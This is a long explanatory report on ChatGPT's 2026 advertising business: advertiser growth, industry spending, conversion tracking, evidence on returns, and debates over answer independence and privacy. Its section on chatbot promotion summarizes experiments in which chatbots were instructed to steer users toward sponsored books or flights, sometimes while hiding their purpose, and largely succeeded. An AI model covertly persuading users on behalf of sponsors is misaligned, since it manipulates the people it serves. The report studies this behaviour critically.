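New advertisers arrived faster after OpenAI removed the minimum and opened Ads Manager in May. Sensor Tower recorded 266 new brands in the week ending May 24, almost four times as many as two weeks earlier. According to PYMNTS's *Software Brands Lead ChatGPT’s Ad Market as Retailers Sit Out*, Similarweb, using different data, counted 3,770 active advertisers in early June, up from 2,585 a week before.

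Similarweb found that many of the newcomers were medium-sized software companies and comparison websites. Sensor Tower's list of the ten largest advertisers between February and May already included companies of this kind, such as the survey provider Jotform and the language-teaching company Preply, alongside Target and Home Depot.

Self-serve buying added many smaller customers, but large brands remained among the biggest buyers. In July, the top ten buyers included Booking Holdings, Expedia, Home Depot, Intuit and L.L. Bean, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s ad inventory expands, attracts big brands despite basic ad tools*.

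### What a "material" share could mean

In financial reporting, "material" means large enough to affect an investor's judgment, and there is no fixed percentage threshold. OpenAI also did not define "small or medium-sized business." Some definitions include companies with several hundred employees, which have much more to spend than a local bakery.

The published figures give only average spending per advertiser. At a $1 billion run rate, that average is $50,000 a year with 20,000 advertisers and $20,000 with 50,000. Even the lower average is more than twice the $9,125 that an American business would spend in a year at the minimum budget of $25 a day.

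A few very large buyers could account for much of the spending without changing the average per advertiser. The table below shows two hypothetical ways 20,000 advertisers could spend $1 billion. Both include 200 large companies and 19,800 smaller ones.

| | Smaller advertisers spend little | Smaller advertisers spend more |
|---|---|---|
| Annual spending per smaller advertiser | $9,125 | $25,000 |
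| Total from 19,800 smaller advertisers | $181 million | $495 million |
| Annual spending per large advertiser | $4.1 million | $2.5 million |
| Smaller advertisers' share of revenue | 18% | About 50% |
| Average across all advertisers | $50,000 | $50,000 |

OpenAI could reasonably call either share material. In both cases, 99% of advertisers spend half the average or less.

Outside data gives some evidence of concentration. Evertune sampled ChatGPT responses and found ads from about 3,200 brands, with the online bank SoFi accounting for 7.1% of the ads. An equal split would have given each brand about 0.03%. Sensor Tower's spring data was less concentrated. Best Buy led with 2.43% of impressions over the whole period, and The AI Ad Economy concluded that no single advertiser dominated. The SoFi and Best Buy figures are shares of ads, not of spending, and prices vary widely between advertisers.

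Average spending may have fallen further in the autumn. EconoTimes reported a $2 billion run rate for the period before the holidays, which works out to $20,000 a year for each of 100,000 advertisers. Some of those advertisers had stopped buying ads, so the average for active ones was higher. If only half were still buying, it would be $40,000.

Small advertisers can grow in number without gaining a larger share of revenue, because large advertisers may also be spending more. David Dugan, who leads OpenAI's advertising sales, wrote in a post that the earliest partners were "now scaling in substantial ways" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*). He did not name them or give amounts. A large retailer that raised its annual spending from $2 million to $4 million would add as much revenue as about 220 new businesses on the minimum budget.

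### The industries that spend most

Shopping and retail was the largest category in the United States in August, but its share had fallen sharply since April. PPC Land published Sensor Tower's estimates of how American spending on ChatGPT ads divided among industries:

| Category | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping and retail | 37% | 21% |
| Software | 13% | 16% |
| Financial services | 2% | 13% |
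| Travel | 5% | 11% |
| Health and wellness | 1% | 5% |
| All others | 42% | 34% |

Financial services grew the most. In April, Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, was the only company from that category among the 100 biggest spenders. By August, four of the top ten were financial companies, though Sensor Tower did not name them.

These estimates imply that financial services spending grew much more than the tripling reported in PPC Land's headline. The category's share of American spending rose from 2% in April to 13% in August, while total spending was also growing. If the total only doubled, financial companies spent 13 times as much in August as in April. The article also warned that their spending could have fallen in dollars, but that would have required total spending to drop by about 85%, which is incompatible with OpenAI's growth.

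Retailers probably spent more as well. Their share fell by less than half, so their spending rose if total spending grew by more than about 76%.

PPC Land suggested that financial companies had waited for better tools to measure results, and that they can afford expensive ads because each customer is worth a lot over time. A simpler explanation for part of the increase is that OpenAI ended its blanket ban on ads in conversations involving financial or medical advice in April. A credit card company had much less reason to advertise in ChatGPT when its ad could not appear below a question about choosing a card. The ban also affected health and wellness advertisers, and their share grew too.

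Eight of the top ten American advertisers in Similarweb's June ranking sold software or services to businesses. They included Monday.com, whose software helps teams manage projects, the website builder Framer and the business software company SAP. The other two were Home Depot and the printing company VistaPrint. Business software also had the largest share in Seer Interactive's data, with 21.7% of about 51,000 ad impressions.

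Both findings can be true, because eight software companies can fill most of a top ten while hundreds of retailers together spend more. Sensor Tower's spring data came only from ChatGPT's Android app, while Similarweb's published figures on how often ads appear cover desktop computers. People may be more likely to compare business software at a desk and to shop on a phone.

### Why companies say they buy, and why analysts think they do

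OpenAI has named few of its advertisers, and its examples focus on results. In October it cited WeightWatchers, the wellness brand Dose and the bag maker Portland Leather, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*. For each, it gave a favorable figure from a measurement firm but no explanation from the advertiser of why it chose ChatGPT.

Most of the published explanations therefore come from analysts. Debra Aho Williamson, who writes The AI Ad Economy, argued that retailers advertise partly out of fear. If people decide what to buy inside ChatGPT, retailers can no longer see how those decisions are made, but ads can show them what makes people click. Williamson suggested that media companies, which bought about a tenth of the ads in the spring, may have a similar motive because they worry that ChatGPT will send fewer readers to their websites.

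Software companies have reason to advertise on ChatGPT because their customers often research a purchase at length, and ChatGPT is a convenient place to compare products. Subscription revenue can also cover a high advertising cost over time. A company that spends $220 on ads for each new subscriber and earns $50 a month from that person recovers the money in less than five months.

These explanations are plausible, but they are inferred from which industries bought ads, not from interviews with the buyers. A company may have bought ads for a simpler reason, such as free credits from OpenAI or a budget set aside for testing new services.

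### Why the outside counts disagree

Measurement firms cannot see OpenAI's customer list, so they count the advertisers whose ads they encounter. Sensor Tower and Similarweb use panels of people who share data about what they see. Martechvibe's *Similarweb Launches AI Ads Intelligence for ChatGPT and Google AI* emphasized that Similarweb's data comes from panel members' own conversations. Adthena instead monitors a set of prompts and records which brands' ads appear (*The ChatGPT Ads Share of Search Index*, 2026). PPC Land reported Adthena's July count.

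| Firm | Period in 2026 | Advertisers counted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower | February 10 to May 24 | 1,419 | US panel, Android app |
| Similarweb | Week ending June 8 | 3,770 | Panel members' conversations |
| Adthena | July 13–20 | 7,378 | Monitored prompts in several countries |
| Sensor Tower | August | About 1,200 | US panel, mobile and desktop |

Sensor Tower's August count is far below the 20,000 advertisers that OpenAI had worldwide. Part of the gap comes from advertisers outside the United States, but panels also miss small businesses. A shop that spends $25 a day at $30 per thousand impressions buys about 25,000 impressions a month. A panel that records one in every 100,000 impressions would have only about a 22% chance of recording the shop's ad even once. A retailer that spends $300,000 buys 10 million impressions, and the same panel would record about 100 of them.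 Panel data is therefore much better for ranking large advertisers than for estimating how many small ones there are.

Monitoring prompts has a different weakness, because the results depend on which questions the firm asks. A set with many questions about accounting software will turn up many accounting software companies. Monitoring prompts can also exaggerate growth. Adthena said ad placements grew 97-fold between April and June, but OpenAI's revenue grew only about 2.5-fold in a typical two-month period that spring and summer. Even allowing for falling prices, most of the 97-fold increase probably reflects what Adthena was monitoring.

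The two methods also gave opposite results on when ads appear. Search Engine Land reported that Adthena's early test of more than 1,500 prompts found most ads after the first question. Similarweb found that 66.3% appeared after the second prompt or later. OpenAI may have changed its system between the two studies. A test of mostly single questions would also find few ads later in a conversation.

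Even figures from the same firm can be hard to reconcile. The AI Ad Economy reported that Sensor Tower's running total rose from over 600 brands in early April to over 950 at the start of May, an increase of roughly 350 in a month. EMARKETER later cited Sensor Tower data showing about 300 advertisers in all of April. The later count may group brands by owner, since its top ten includes Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com and Priceline. Sensor Tower cautions that its estimates "may not accurately represent metrics for any app or advertiser" and presents them as a guide to trends.

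## Do the ads bring advertisers new customers?

Some advertisers have gained customers from ChatGPT ads, but the best independent data suggests that the ads cost most online shops more than they brought in. Researchers Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze found that online shops earned an average of $0.89 per US visit from a ChatGPT ad, compared with $2.45 per visit from a Google search ad, Rijo reported. Their data ends on August 22, 2026. OpenAI has published much better results from a few advertisers it selected. Neither set of figures shows how many customers would have bought without the ad.

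### How OpenAI matches a sale to an ad

Advertisers can report sales to OpenAI in two ways. The Pixel, a short piece of code on the advertiser's website, reports what visitors do there, such as viewing a product, adding it to the cart or placing an order, and how much they spend. The Conversions API sends similar reports from the advertiser's server and can also include actions outside a web browser, such as installing an app. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* recommends using both. If both report the same order with the same ID, OpenAI counts it once.

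Suppose someone clicks an ad for meal kits. OpenAI adds a code to the end of the web address that opens, and the Pixel saves the code in a cookie, a small file in the person's browser. If the person later places an order, the Pixel reports it with the code, and OpenAI can match the order to the click. The cookie lasts 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Measurement Pixel*.

This method fails if the person deletes the cookie or orders on another device. As a backup, the Pixel can detect details customers type into forms, such as an email address, and send OpenAI a scrambled version called a hash. The same address always produces the same hash, so OpenAI can look for a match without receiving the address. OpenAI turned this feature on by default for existing Pixels on August 17, though advertisers can opt out.

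OpenAI may also estimate how many of the unmatched sales came from ads, using patterns in the sales it could match. The total an advertiser sees can include these estimates. In August, PPC Land noted that OpenAI had not disclosed what share of the total was estimated.

A sale counts only if it happens within a set time after a click on the ad. OpenAI's documentation gives no standard length for this window, but an August screenshot of Ads Manager showed 30 days. OpenAI separately reports purchases by people who saw an ad in the previous day but did not click it. These purchases do not affect the main conversion total or what the advertiser pays.

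Advertisers see total conversions for each campaign, ad group and ad, usually within one or two days. A meal-kit company, for example, can learn that an ad led to twelve orders, but not what the customers asked ChatGPT.

This evidence shows only that a sale followed an ad. A regular customer who was about to order anyway counts the same as someone who had never heard of the company.

### What OpenAI's examples show

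An unnamed online retailer in OpenAI's August 31 announcement got $3 in attributed sales for every $1 it spent on ads.

The retailer also has to pay for the goods, so $3 in sales from $1 of ads is not a $2 profit. At a 30% gross margin, the share of the price left after paying for the goods, $3 in sales leaves 90 cents, and the retailer loses 10 cents after paying for the ad. At a 40% margin, it keeps $1.20 and earns 20 cents.

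The result also depends on incremental sales, the sales that would not have happened without the ad. If half the customers would have bought anyway, the ad added only $1.50 in sales:

| Gross margin | Profit per $1 of ads if every sale is incremental | Profit per $1 of ads if half the sales are incremental |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$0.10 | −$0.55 |
| 40% | $0.20 | −$0.40 |

If the retailer's margin were 40%, the ads would have to have caused at least 83% of the sales for it to break even. OpenAI disclosed neither the margin nor the share of sales the ads caused, so it is unclear whether the retailer made or lost money.

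Repeat purchases could make the ads profitable. If half the sales were incremental and each of those customers later placed a second order of the same size, the retailer with a 40% margin would earn 20 cents per dollar spent on ads instead of losing 40 cents.

In OpenAI's other example, from an unnamed technology partner, new customers made up more than 80% of the ad traffic. OpenAI did not say how many of these visitors bought anything or how the figure compares with other ads. If new customers also made up 80% of the traffic from the same companies' Google ads, the figure would show no advantage for ChatGPT. Some of the new customers might also have found the companies without the ChatGPT ads.

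OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers to choose from, so it could probably have found a retailer with a threefold return even if the typical advertiser lost money on its ads.

OpenAI has also published examples with named companies. In OpenAI's *Jotform builds a new discovery and acquisition playbook*, the online form company Jotform reported that more than 10% of clicks on its ChatGPT ads in July led to a signup. Each signup cost about 30% less than one from paid search and 60% less than one from paid social media.

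These results are strong, but the sample ad offered a free form, so a signup is not necessarily a sale. OpenAI did not report how many of the new users later paid. Jotform had also made more than 100 changes to its campaigns since April, and improving the pages its ads linked to multiplied the signup rate by 2.5. A company that runs its first ad without this work should probably expect weaker results.

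### Why agencies complained

Advertisers had complained about measurement since the pilot. In March, executives at two agencies could not show that the ads had produced any measurable business result for their clients, Perloff reported in *OpenAI's First Advertisers Can't Prove ChatGPT Ads Work*. The Keyword reported that a technical fault kept advertisers from seeing their own campaign data.

OpenAI responded with the Pixel, the Conversions API and pay-per-click ads. When it announced them in May, it acknowledged that better measurement was among advertisers' most requested features. AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* (2026) covered the response to these tools in June. Robert Tadros, who runs the agency Impressive, compared the ads to Google's early days and thought the benefit lay "in being first, not being efficient".

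In late August, several agencies reported that the ads were still not producing results. Peter Jaffray of Choice OMG, a Canadian agency, had spent $415 on three campaigns over two weeks in June. The ads appeared nearly 9,000 times and got 60 clicks at about $7 each, but nobody bought anything, according to MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing*. Nicholas Verity, who runs the agency Cleverly, also got no conversions from a campaign and paused it.

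Sixty clicks are too few to judge whether the ads work. Kaiser and Schulze found that 1.17% of visits from Google search ads led to a purchase. At that rate, a campaign with 60 clicks would end without a sale about half the time. In iPromote's *OpenAI Just Opened the Door to ChatGPT Advertising*, the head of the company, which runs ads for small businesses, recommended spending $4,000 to $5,000 over several weeks. At $4 per click, $4,500 would buy about 1,125 clicks, which would lead to about 13 sales at the Google rate. iPromote benefits when businesses spend more on ads, but the extra clicks would make the results more reliable.

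Verity's other, stronger complaint was that OpenAI reported 57 clicks, while Google Analytics, a widely used tool for counting website visitors, recorded fewer than 20 visits. If Verity paid for all 57 clicks, each recorded visit cost at least three times the price of a click. Daniel Johnson of We Scale Startups had also seen mismatches, sometimes with more visits than clicks, so double counting by OpenAI cannot explain all of them.

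Even one of OpenAI's success stories includes a similar gap between ad clicks and recorded website visits. Stream, which sells chat and video tools to software developers, found that more than 70% of its ad clicks between June 5 and August 5 became website visits, according to OpenAI's *Stream turns developer questions into qualified pipeline*. OpenAI presented this as a good result, but up to 30% of the clicks did not lead to a recorded visit.

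OpenAI says on its help page that its conversion totals may differ from those of other tools for several reasons, including different time windows, duplicate reports, its own estimates, and browser or consent settings that block tracking. It says a difference "does not necessarily indicate an error". Blocked tracking could also hide visits from Google Analytics, but it would have to be very common to account for two thirds of Verity's clicks.

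Some agencies were disappointed, but Evan Engler, who buys ads for clients of Common Thread Collective, reported that OpenAI's automatic "Maximize results" bidding had made ChatGPT competitive with Google and Meta. One client's click rate more than doubled on the first day, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*. Engler gave no sales figures, and he did not respond publicly when Jaffray asked whether the campaigns were producing conversions or just clicks.

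### How the ads compare with Google search

Kaiser and Schulze had far more data than any of these agencies. They studied nearly 10 billion visits to 1,898 online shops between June 2025 and August 2026. They compared paid ads at 387 shops, 102 of which had complete revenue data, according to Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026). Grips Intelligence, a market research company, supplied the data from the shops' Google Analytics accounts.

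The last two rows of the table follow from the study's other figures:

| | ChatGPT ads | Google search ads |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that led to a purchase | 0.37% | 1.17% |
| Revenue per visit | $0.89 | $2.45 |
| Revenue per $1 of ads | $0.52 | $3.40 |
| Implied price per click | $1.72 | $0.72 |
| Implied ad cost per purchase | About $465 | About $62 |

ChatGPT ads earned less than Google ads because their visitors bought about a third as often. These figures also imply that the average order was slightly larger for ChatGPT, at about $240 compared with $210.

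The revenue per visit is more reliable than the return on ad spend. To calculate the return of $0.52 per dollar spent, the researchers divided revenue from many shops by the $1.72 per click that one known account had paid. Other advertisers paid much more, including an online retailer that reported an average of $4.41 per click. At that price, a shop with the study's average revenue per visit would get back only about $0.20 per dollar spent, and at the study's purchase rate, each sale would cost nearly $1,200 in ads.

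Kaiser and Schulze calculated that the price of a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to fall to about $0.26 to give shops the same return as a Google search ad. OpenAI's retailer with the threefold return must have paid much less than $1.72 per click or made far more than the study's average of $0.89 in sales per click. At $1.72 per click, it would have needed $5.16 in sales per click, almost six times that average.

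Among the 102 advertisers with complete revenue data, 82% recorded no purchases from their ChatGPT ads. This figure may make the ads look less effective than they are, because many of these advertisers may have run only small tests, and at the 0.37% purchase rate a shop needs about 187 visits to have an even chance of a sale. A small shop that tries the ads may still pay for a few hundred clicks and sell nothing.

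The study probably misses some sales that the ads helped cause. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, an earlier paper by the same researchers that also used Grips data, credited each sale to the last channel that brought the customer to the shop. It warned that this method understates the role of channels where people discover products. If someone sees a brand in a ChatGPT ad, then searches for its name on Google days later and buys, the method credits the sale to Google.

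This bias may be large, but it also affects unpaid links in ChatGPT's answers, and Schulze reported that those links performed substantially better than the ads. The way people use ChatGPT is therefore less likely to be the only cause of the ads' weak results. The links probably did better partly because a person who follows one is acting on a recommendation, while an ad below the answer may be for something the person did not ask for.

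The study also covers an early period. OpenAI began offering bidding for conversions in June and made automatic bidding the default for eligible new ad groups only in August, so results may have improved since.

ChatGPT ads also have a lower click rate than Google search ads, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The Keyword put the ChatGPT rate at 0.91% during the pilot, about one seventh of Google's. Similarweb's overall figure for ChatGPT in May was 0.68%. Jaffray's ads got about 0.6%, roughly a third of the 2% the agency usually gets from search. Click rates matter less to a business that pays per click. In *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast*, Osmundson (2026) advised advertisers to judge the ads by sales and serious inquiries, because cheap clicks and comparisons with Google can both mislead.

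### Would the customers have bought anyway?

Advertisers can find out whether the ads bring in new customers with a controlled test, which shows ads to one group, withholds them from a similar group and compares total sales. OpenAI decides who sees each ad, so it could randomly assign people in the same audience to the two groups. Advertisers can run a rougher test themselves by advertising in some regions and not in others, as BlueAlpha's *How to Measure Whether ChatGPT Ads Actually Drive Revenue* explains. BlueAlpha, which sells measurement services, says this became possible in May, when OpenAI introduced location targeting.

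Suppose a shop divides its regions into two groups that each normally bring in 10,000 orders a month, and advertises in only one. That group brings in 10,500 orders while the other stays at 10,000, so the ads added about 500. If Ads Manager credits the ads with 1,000 orders, about half of those would have come in without the ads.

This test would be much less useful to a small shop. With 1,000 orders in each group, the same 5% increase would be 50 orders, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about 45. With 10,000 orders in each group, the increase would be 500 orders, well above the difference of about 140 that chance typically produces.

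No randomized test of ChatGPT ads appears to be public. In August, PPC Land reported that the platform still lacked incrementality testing. OpenAI now lists outside measurement firms that advertisers can connect to their accounts, and its *Set up Measurement Partner Integrations* says that some of them measure incremental effects.

One of those firms, INCRMNTAL, published an estimate in the spring that was much more favorable to ChatGPT than Kaiser and Schulze's results. The estimate came from a statistical model instead of a randomized test and covered 30 days of spending by several advertisers. Ordinary tracking put the cost of a conversion at $142.68 on ChatGPT and $38.76 on search. After INCRMNTAL estimated which results the ads had caused, ChatGPT was slightly cheaper, with a cost index of 91 versus 101 for Google.

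INCRMNTAL explains the difference by saying that people who sign up after describing a problem to ChatGPT in detail are more likely to go on to do what the advertiser wants. That is plausible, but the firm compared only about $1 million of spending on ChatGPT with $27 million on Google, and called the ChatGPT sample "tiny". A ten-point difference is small for such a sample, and INCRMNTAL published no margin of error. It also sells the software that produced the estimate. Social media ads did far better than ads on ChatGPT or Google, with an index of 42, so even on these figures ChatGPT was an expensive way to gain customers.

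The two sets of results may also differ because Kaiser and Schulze measured purchases from online shops, while INCRMNTAL's examples were signups and app installations followed by another action. ChatGPT ads might work better for a service that people research and then keep using than for a shop selling individual products. Jotform's results fit that pattern, though they are also the kind OpenAI would choose to publish.

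There is little evidence from the autumn. Natural Intelligence, which runs the comparison websites BestMoney and Top10, was getting more than 1% of its finance conversions from ChatGPT ads by late November, according to *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner's finance conversions* (Constantin, 2026). This shows that a company can get regular business from the ads, but not whether the business was profitable. The ads did better than average if they took 0.5% of the company's finance advertising budget and much worse if they took 3%, but the company did not give the share.

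Advertisers' Black Friday and Cyber Monday results do not appear to have been public by early December. The higher run rate that OpenAI's finance chief gave after Cyber Monday measures advertisers' spending on the ads, not their sales. Holiday sales figures will also need a comparison group, because many people who click on an ad that week already plan to buy something.

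## Do the ads affect ChatGPT's answers or users' trust?

No public evidence shows that advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers, but nobody has published a test that could detect a modest influence. OpenAI reports that the ads have not reduced users' trust, but it has not published the data. Experiments with other chatbots help explain why critics worry. When researchers told a chatbot to promote certain products, people chose those products far more often, and few noticed the promotion.

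### What OpenAI promises

When OpenAI began testing ads in February, it said that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It promised to label every ad as sponsored and keep it visually separate from the answer. It also said that advertisers have no access to users' "chats, chat history, memories, or personal details." OpenAI restated these commitments in its August 31 announcement.

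OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that advertisers' money does not change ChatGPT's answers, but ads can affect users even if it keeps that promise. The company uses private conversations to choose ads, and promises only that advertisers do not see those conversations. The need for ad revenue could also lead OpenAI to design ChatGPT to keep people using it longer or to bring up shopping more often, even if no advertiser influences a particular answer.

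### Do advertisers appear more often in the answers?

OpenAI's main technical safeguard is to run ads on models and code separate from those that generate ChatGPT's replies. If that separation works as described, an advertiser cannot change the reply above its ad by winning the auction.

Even with this separation, advertising could influence ChatGPT's answers more gradually. OpenAI could train the answering model on material that favors advertisers, or instruct it to recommend products more often, without involving the ad system. No published evidence suggests that it has done either. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which compared the stated ad policies of several chatbots in May, found no documented case of a live system that auctions space inside the text of an answer.

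The first detailed academic study of the ads supports the promise to keep them visibly separate. Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated accounts and held more than 127,000 conversations with ChatGPT, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers and found them clearly separated from the replies, though this does not show whether the replies were neutral.

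SE Ranking, a company that makes search marketing software, came closer to testing this. It sent ChatGPT more than 50,000 commercial prompts and found ads below about 26% of the replies, according to Search Engine Land's *Study: ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts*. It then checked whether the advertiser also appeared in the reply:

| Advertiser's presence in the reply | Share |
|---|---|
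| ChatGPT mentioned the brand | 4.44% |
| ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source | 3.63% |
| ChatGPT cited the exact page that the ad linked to | 0.09% |

More than 95% of the replies did not mention the advertiser, so these results rule out a simple arrangement in which buying an ad also buys a recommendation. MediaPost reported that 11.53% of advertisers in Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of its search engine, were also cited in the answer.

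The figures do not rule out a smaller advantage, because SE Ranking did not report how often ChatGPT mentions the same brands when they are not advertising. If that rate were 4.4%, the ads would have made no difference, but if it were 3%, advertisers would have received almost 50% more mentions than usual. Search Engine Land concluded that buying an ad does not seem to make a brand much more likely to appear in the answer, which is plausible, but the data are not enough to show it.

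The comparison with Google has the same weakness. Google's advertisers may be better known, or its ads may fit the question better, and either would produce more overlap without favoritism. About one in seven ChatGPT ads had almost nothing to do with the prompt, so ChatGPT's answers would be unlikely to mention those advertisers.

### What happens when a chatbot promotes products

Several experiments have measured what could happen if a company did let sponsors influence a chatbot's answers. The most thorough, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalog and let them keep it or exchange it for $1. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average, and a person who ignored the promotion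 would choose one about 20% of the time.

Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five advanced models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
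| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade while hiding its purpose | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote. Moving sponsored books to the front of the list made little difference, but active persuasion raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book to three times the level expected by chance. The labels and warning lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

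None of the five groups saw a neutral answer with a separate ad below it, which is what ChatGPT users normally see. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of OpenAI's current ad cards. If anything, it supports OpenAI's decision to keep ads out of the answers, and it shows how much influence the company could sell if it put them in.

The results may be more relevant to Sponsored Agents, the chats with a business's agent that open when someone clicks an ad. These agents serve the business, and the promise of answer independence covers ChatGPT's own answers. The closest match in the experiment is the chatbot that used persuasion with labels, which led more than half of the participants to a sponsored book. The match is imperfect because that chatbot helped people search a whole catalog, and someone who opens a Sponsored Agent has already shown interest in one company.

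Other researchers found similar effects when they put the promotion inside the answer. Wu and colleagues instructed chatbots to favor a sponsored flight, and most of the 23 models they tested recommended it even though it cost more. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 models, mostly open-source, and got similar results. It also found that the sponsored recommendations largely disappeared when the user added a short request for a comparison table.

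People may not notice ads within a chatbot's answers on their own. In a 2025 study by Tang and colleagues, which *LLMAdBench* (2026) summarizes, 179 participants often missed ads embedded in the answers.

It is less clear how much disclosure helps. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on chatbot persuasion with three groups of about 500 people. One group read beforehand that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and this made the chatbot less persuasive. Salvi and colleagues also measured a drop in persuasiveness, but with only about 400 people in each group, they could not tell whether it was due to chance. Both results are consistent with disclosure having a modest effect.

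In the disclosure experiment, 29.5% of participants who saw no label later reported having seen one that identified the chatbot as AI. Asking ChatGPT users whether they remember a "sponsored" label would therefore be a poor way to find out whether they noticed it.

### Private conversations as advertising data

OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned on February 9, the day the test began, and explained why in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." Hitzig had spent two years at the company working on safety policies and on how it built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

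People have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs. Hitzig argued that building ads on this "archive of human candor" creates a serious risk of manipulation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. She did not object to advertising itself, and accepted that AI models are expensive to run.

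OpenAI's privacy promise addresses only part of this criticism. Under it, advertisers don't see what someone writes about a divorce, but OpenAI's own system could still use it to predict which ad will work. Users can limit the use of past chats, and OpenAI excludes sensitive topics, so the protection depends on how well those exclusions work.

SE Ranking's data raises doubts about whether OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics. In February, OpenAI said that ads could not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics. SE Ranking later found ads on 28.7% of its healthcare prompts and 28.8% of its news and politics prompts, both slightly above the average for all topics. Google's AI Mode showed ads on only 2.6% of healthcare prompts and 6.8% of news and politics prompts.

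This does not prove that OpenAI broke its rules. SE Ranking used commercial prompts and broad categories. It counted a request for help choosing a newspaper subscription as news and politics, for example, though such a request is hardly politically sensitive. OpenAI had also relaxed its rules on medical topics in April. But the figures show that the exclusion is much narrower than a ban on ads near health or politics, which is what many users would have taken the February promise to mean.

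Lurie and colleagues found another pattern that users cannot see. Their simulated accounts represented people from neighborhoods with different incomes, and those from poorer neighborhoods received more ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98. If that held across a $50,000 difference, the odds for the richer account would be:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36 times those for the poorer account

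The researchers could not explain the pattern and did not conclude that OpenAI targets poorer people. Advertisers may have chosen certain locations, or the accounts may have had different kinds of conversations. The researchers found no significant relationship between race and the number of ads, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

### Critics' fears about the business model

Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, announced on February 4 that Claude would stay ad-free. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into causes such as stress or habits, while one that depends on ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

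Anthropic argued that even ads shown outside the chatbot's answers would create an incentive to keep people chatting longer, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. Outsiders cannot easily verify OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent, because a company can increase use by making a product better or harder to stop using.

Four days later, Anthropic made the argument in Super Bowl commercials, which aired on February 8, according to Rijo. They had titles such as "Betrayal" and "Deception" and the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude," according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. In them, actors playing chatbots interrupted personal advice to pitch products.

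Altman replied on X that the commercials were funny but dishonest, because OpenAI would never run ads that way. He said that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, and that OpenAI wanted to bring AI to people who cannot pay for a subscription.

Altman was right that the commercials showed something OpenAI had promised not to do. They put ads inside the answers, while ChatGPT's ads appeared below them. But Anthropic's written argument about incentives also applies to ads that are separate from the answers, and Altman's objection does not address it.

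Anthropic has its own commercial reasons for the pledge. It competes with OpenAI, and because it earns its money from businesses and paid subscriptions, it loses less by giving up ads than a company with a billion mostly unpaying users would. It also left room to change course and promised to explain why if it does. Forrester expects rising costs to eventually push Anthropic toward ads too.

Early in the year, Google showed ads in the AI summaries on its search page but denied having plans for them in its Gemini assistant, Search Engine Journal reported. One of Google's leaders argued that people trust an assistant in a more personal way than they trust a search engine.

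Many critics accept that the first ads were fairly harmless but worry about what will follow. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* called the original format familiar and banal, but predicted that OpenAI would move to more sophisticated ads. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warned that ads could become part of the chatbot's answer. It cited Fidji Simo's suggestion in January that people might soon be able to ask an ad questions before buying.

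Part of this prediction has come true with Sponsored Agents and the visual ads planned for image generation. In August, OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. These formats can all carry labels and stay outside ChatGPT's answers, so they are consistent with OpenAI's promises. But they give users more to keep track of than one box below a reply.

OpenAI also has a strong reason to keep its word. If people believed that advertisers were buying recommendations, some would stop asking ChatGPT what to buy, and the ads would lose much of their value. That risk discourages obvious favoritism more than it discourages gradual changes that few people would notice.

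### The case for a free service with ads

OpenAI's best argument for the ads is that the free service may be worse without them. A student who cannot afford $20 a month may prefer a capable chatbot with ads to one with a low message limit. The benefit is largest where a subscription costs the largest share of people's income.

Hitzig took this argument seriously. In a passage Tangermann quotes in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*, she wanted OpenAI to find a way to "avoid excluding people from these tools" without potentially manipulating them as consumers. The Decoder summarized the alternatives she proposed. OpenAI could use money from business customers to pay for free access, give an independent body real power over how it uses people's data, or put that data under the control of a cooperative that represents them.

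Only the first of these would replace the ad revenue. The other two would change who controls the data, and OpenAI could adopt them and still sell ads. Anthropic already uses revenue from businesses and subscribers to support a free version of Claude, so the approach can work at some scale, but that doesn't show that OpenAI could serve a billion people that way.

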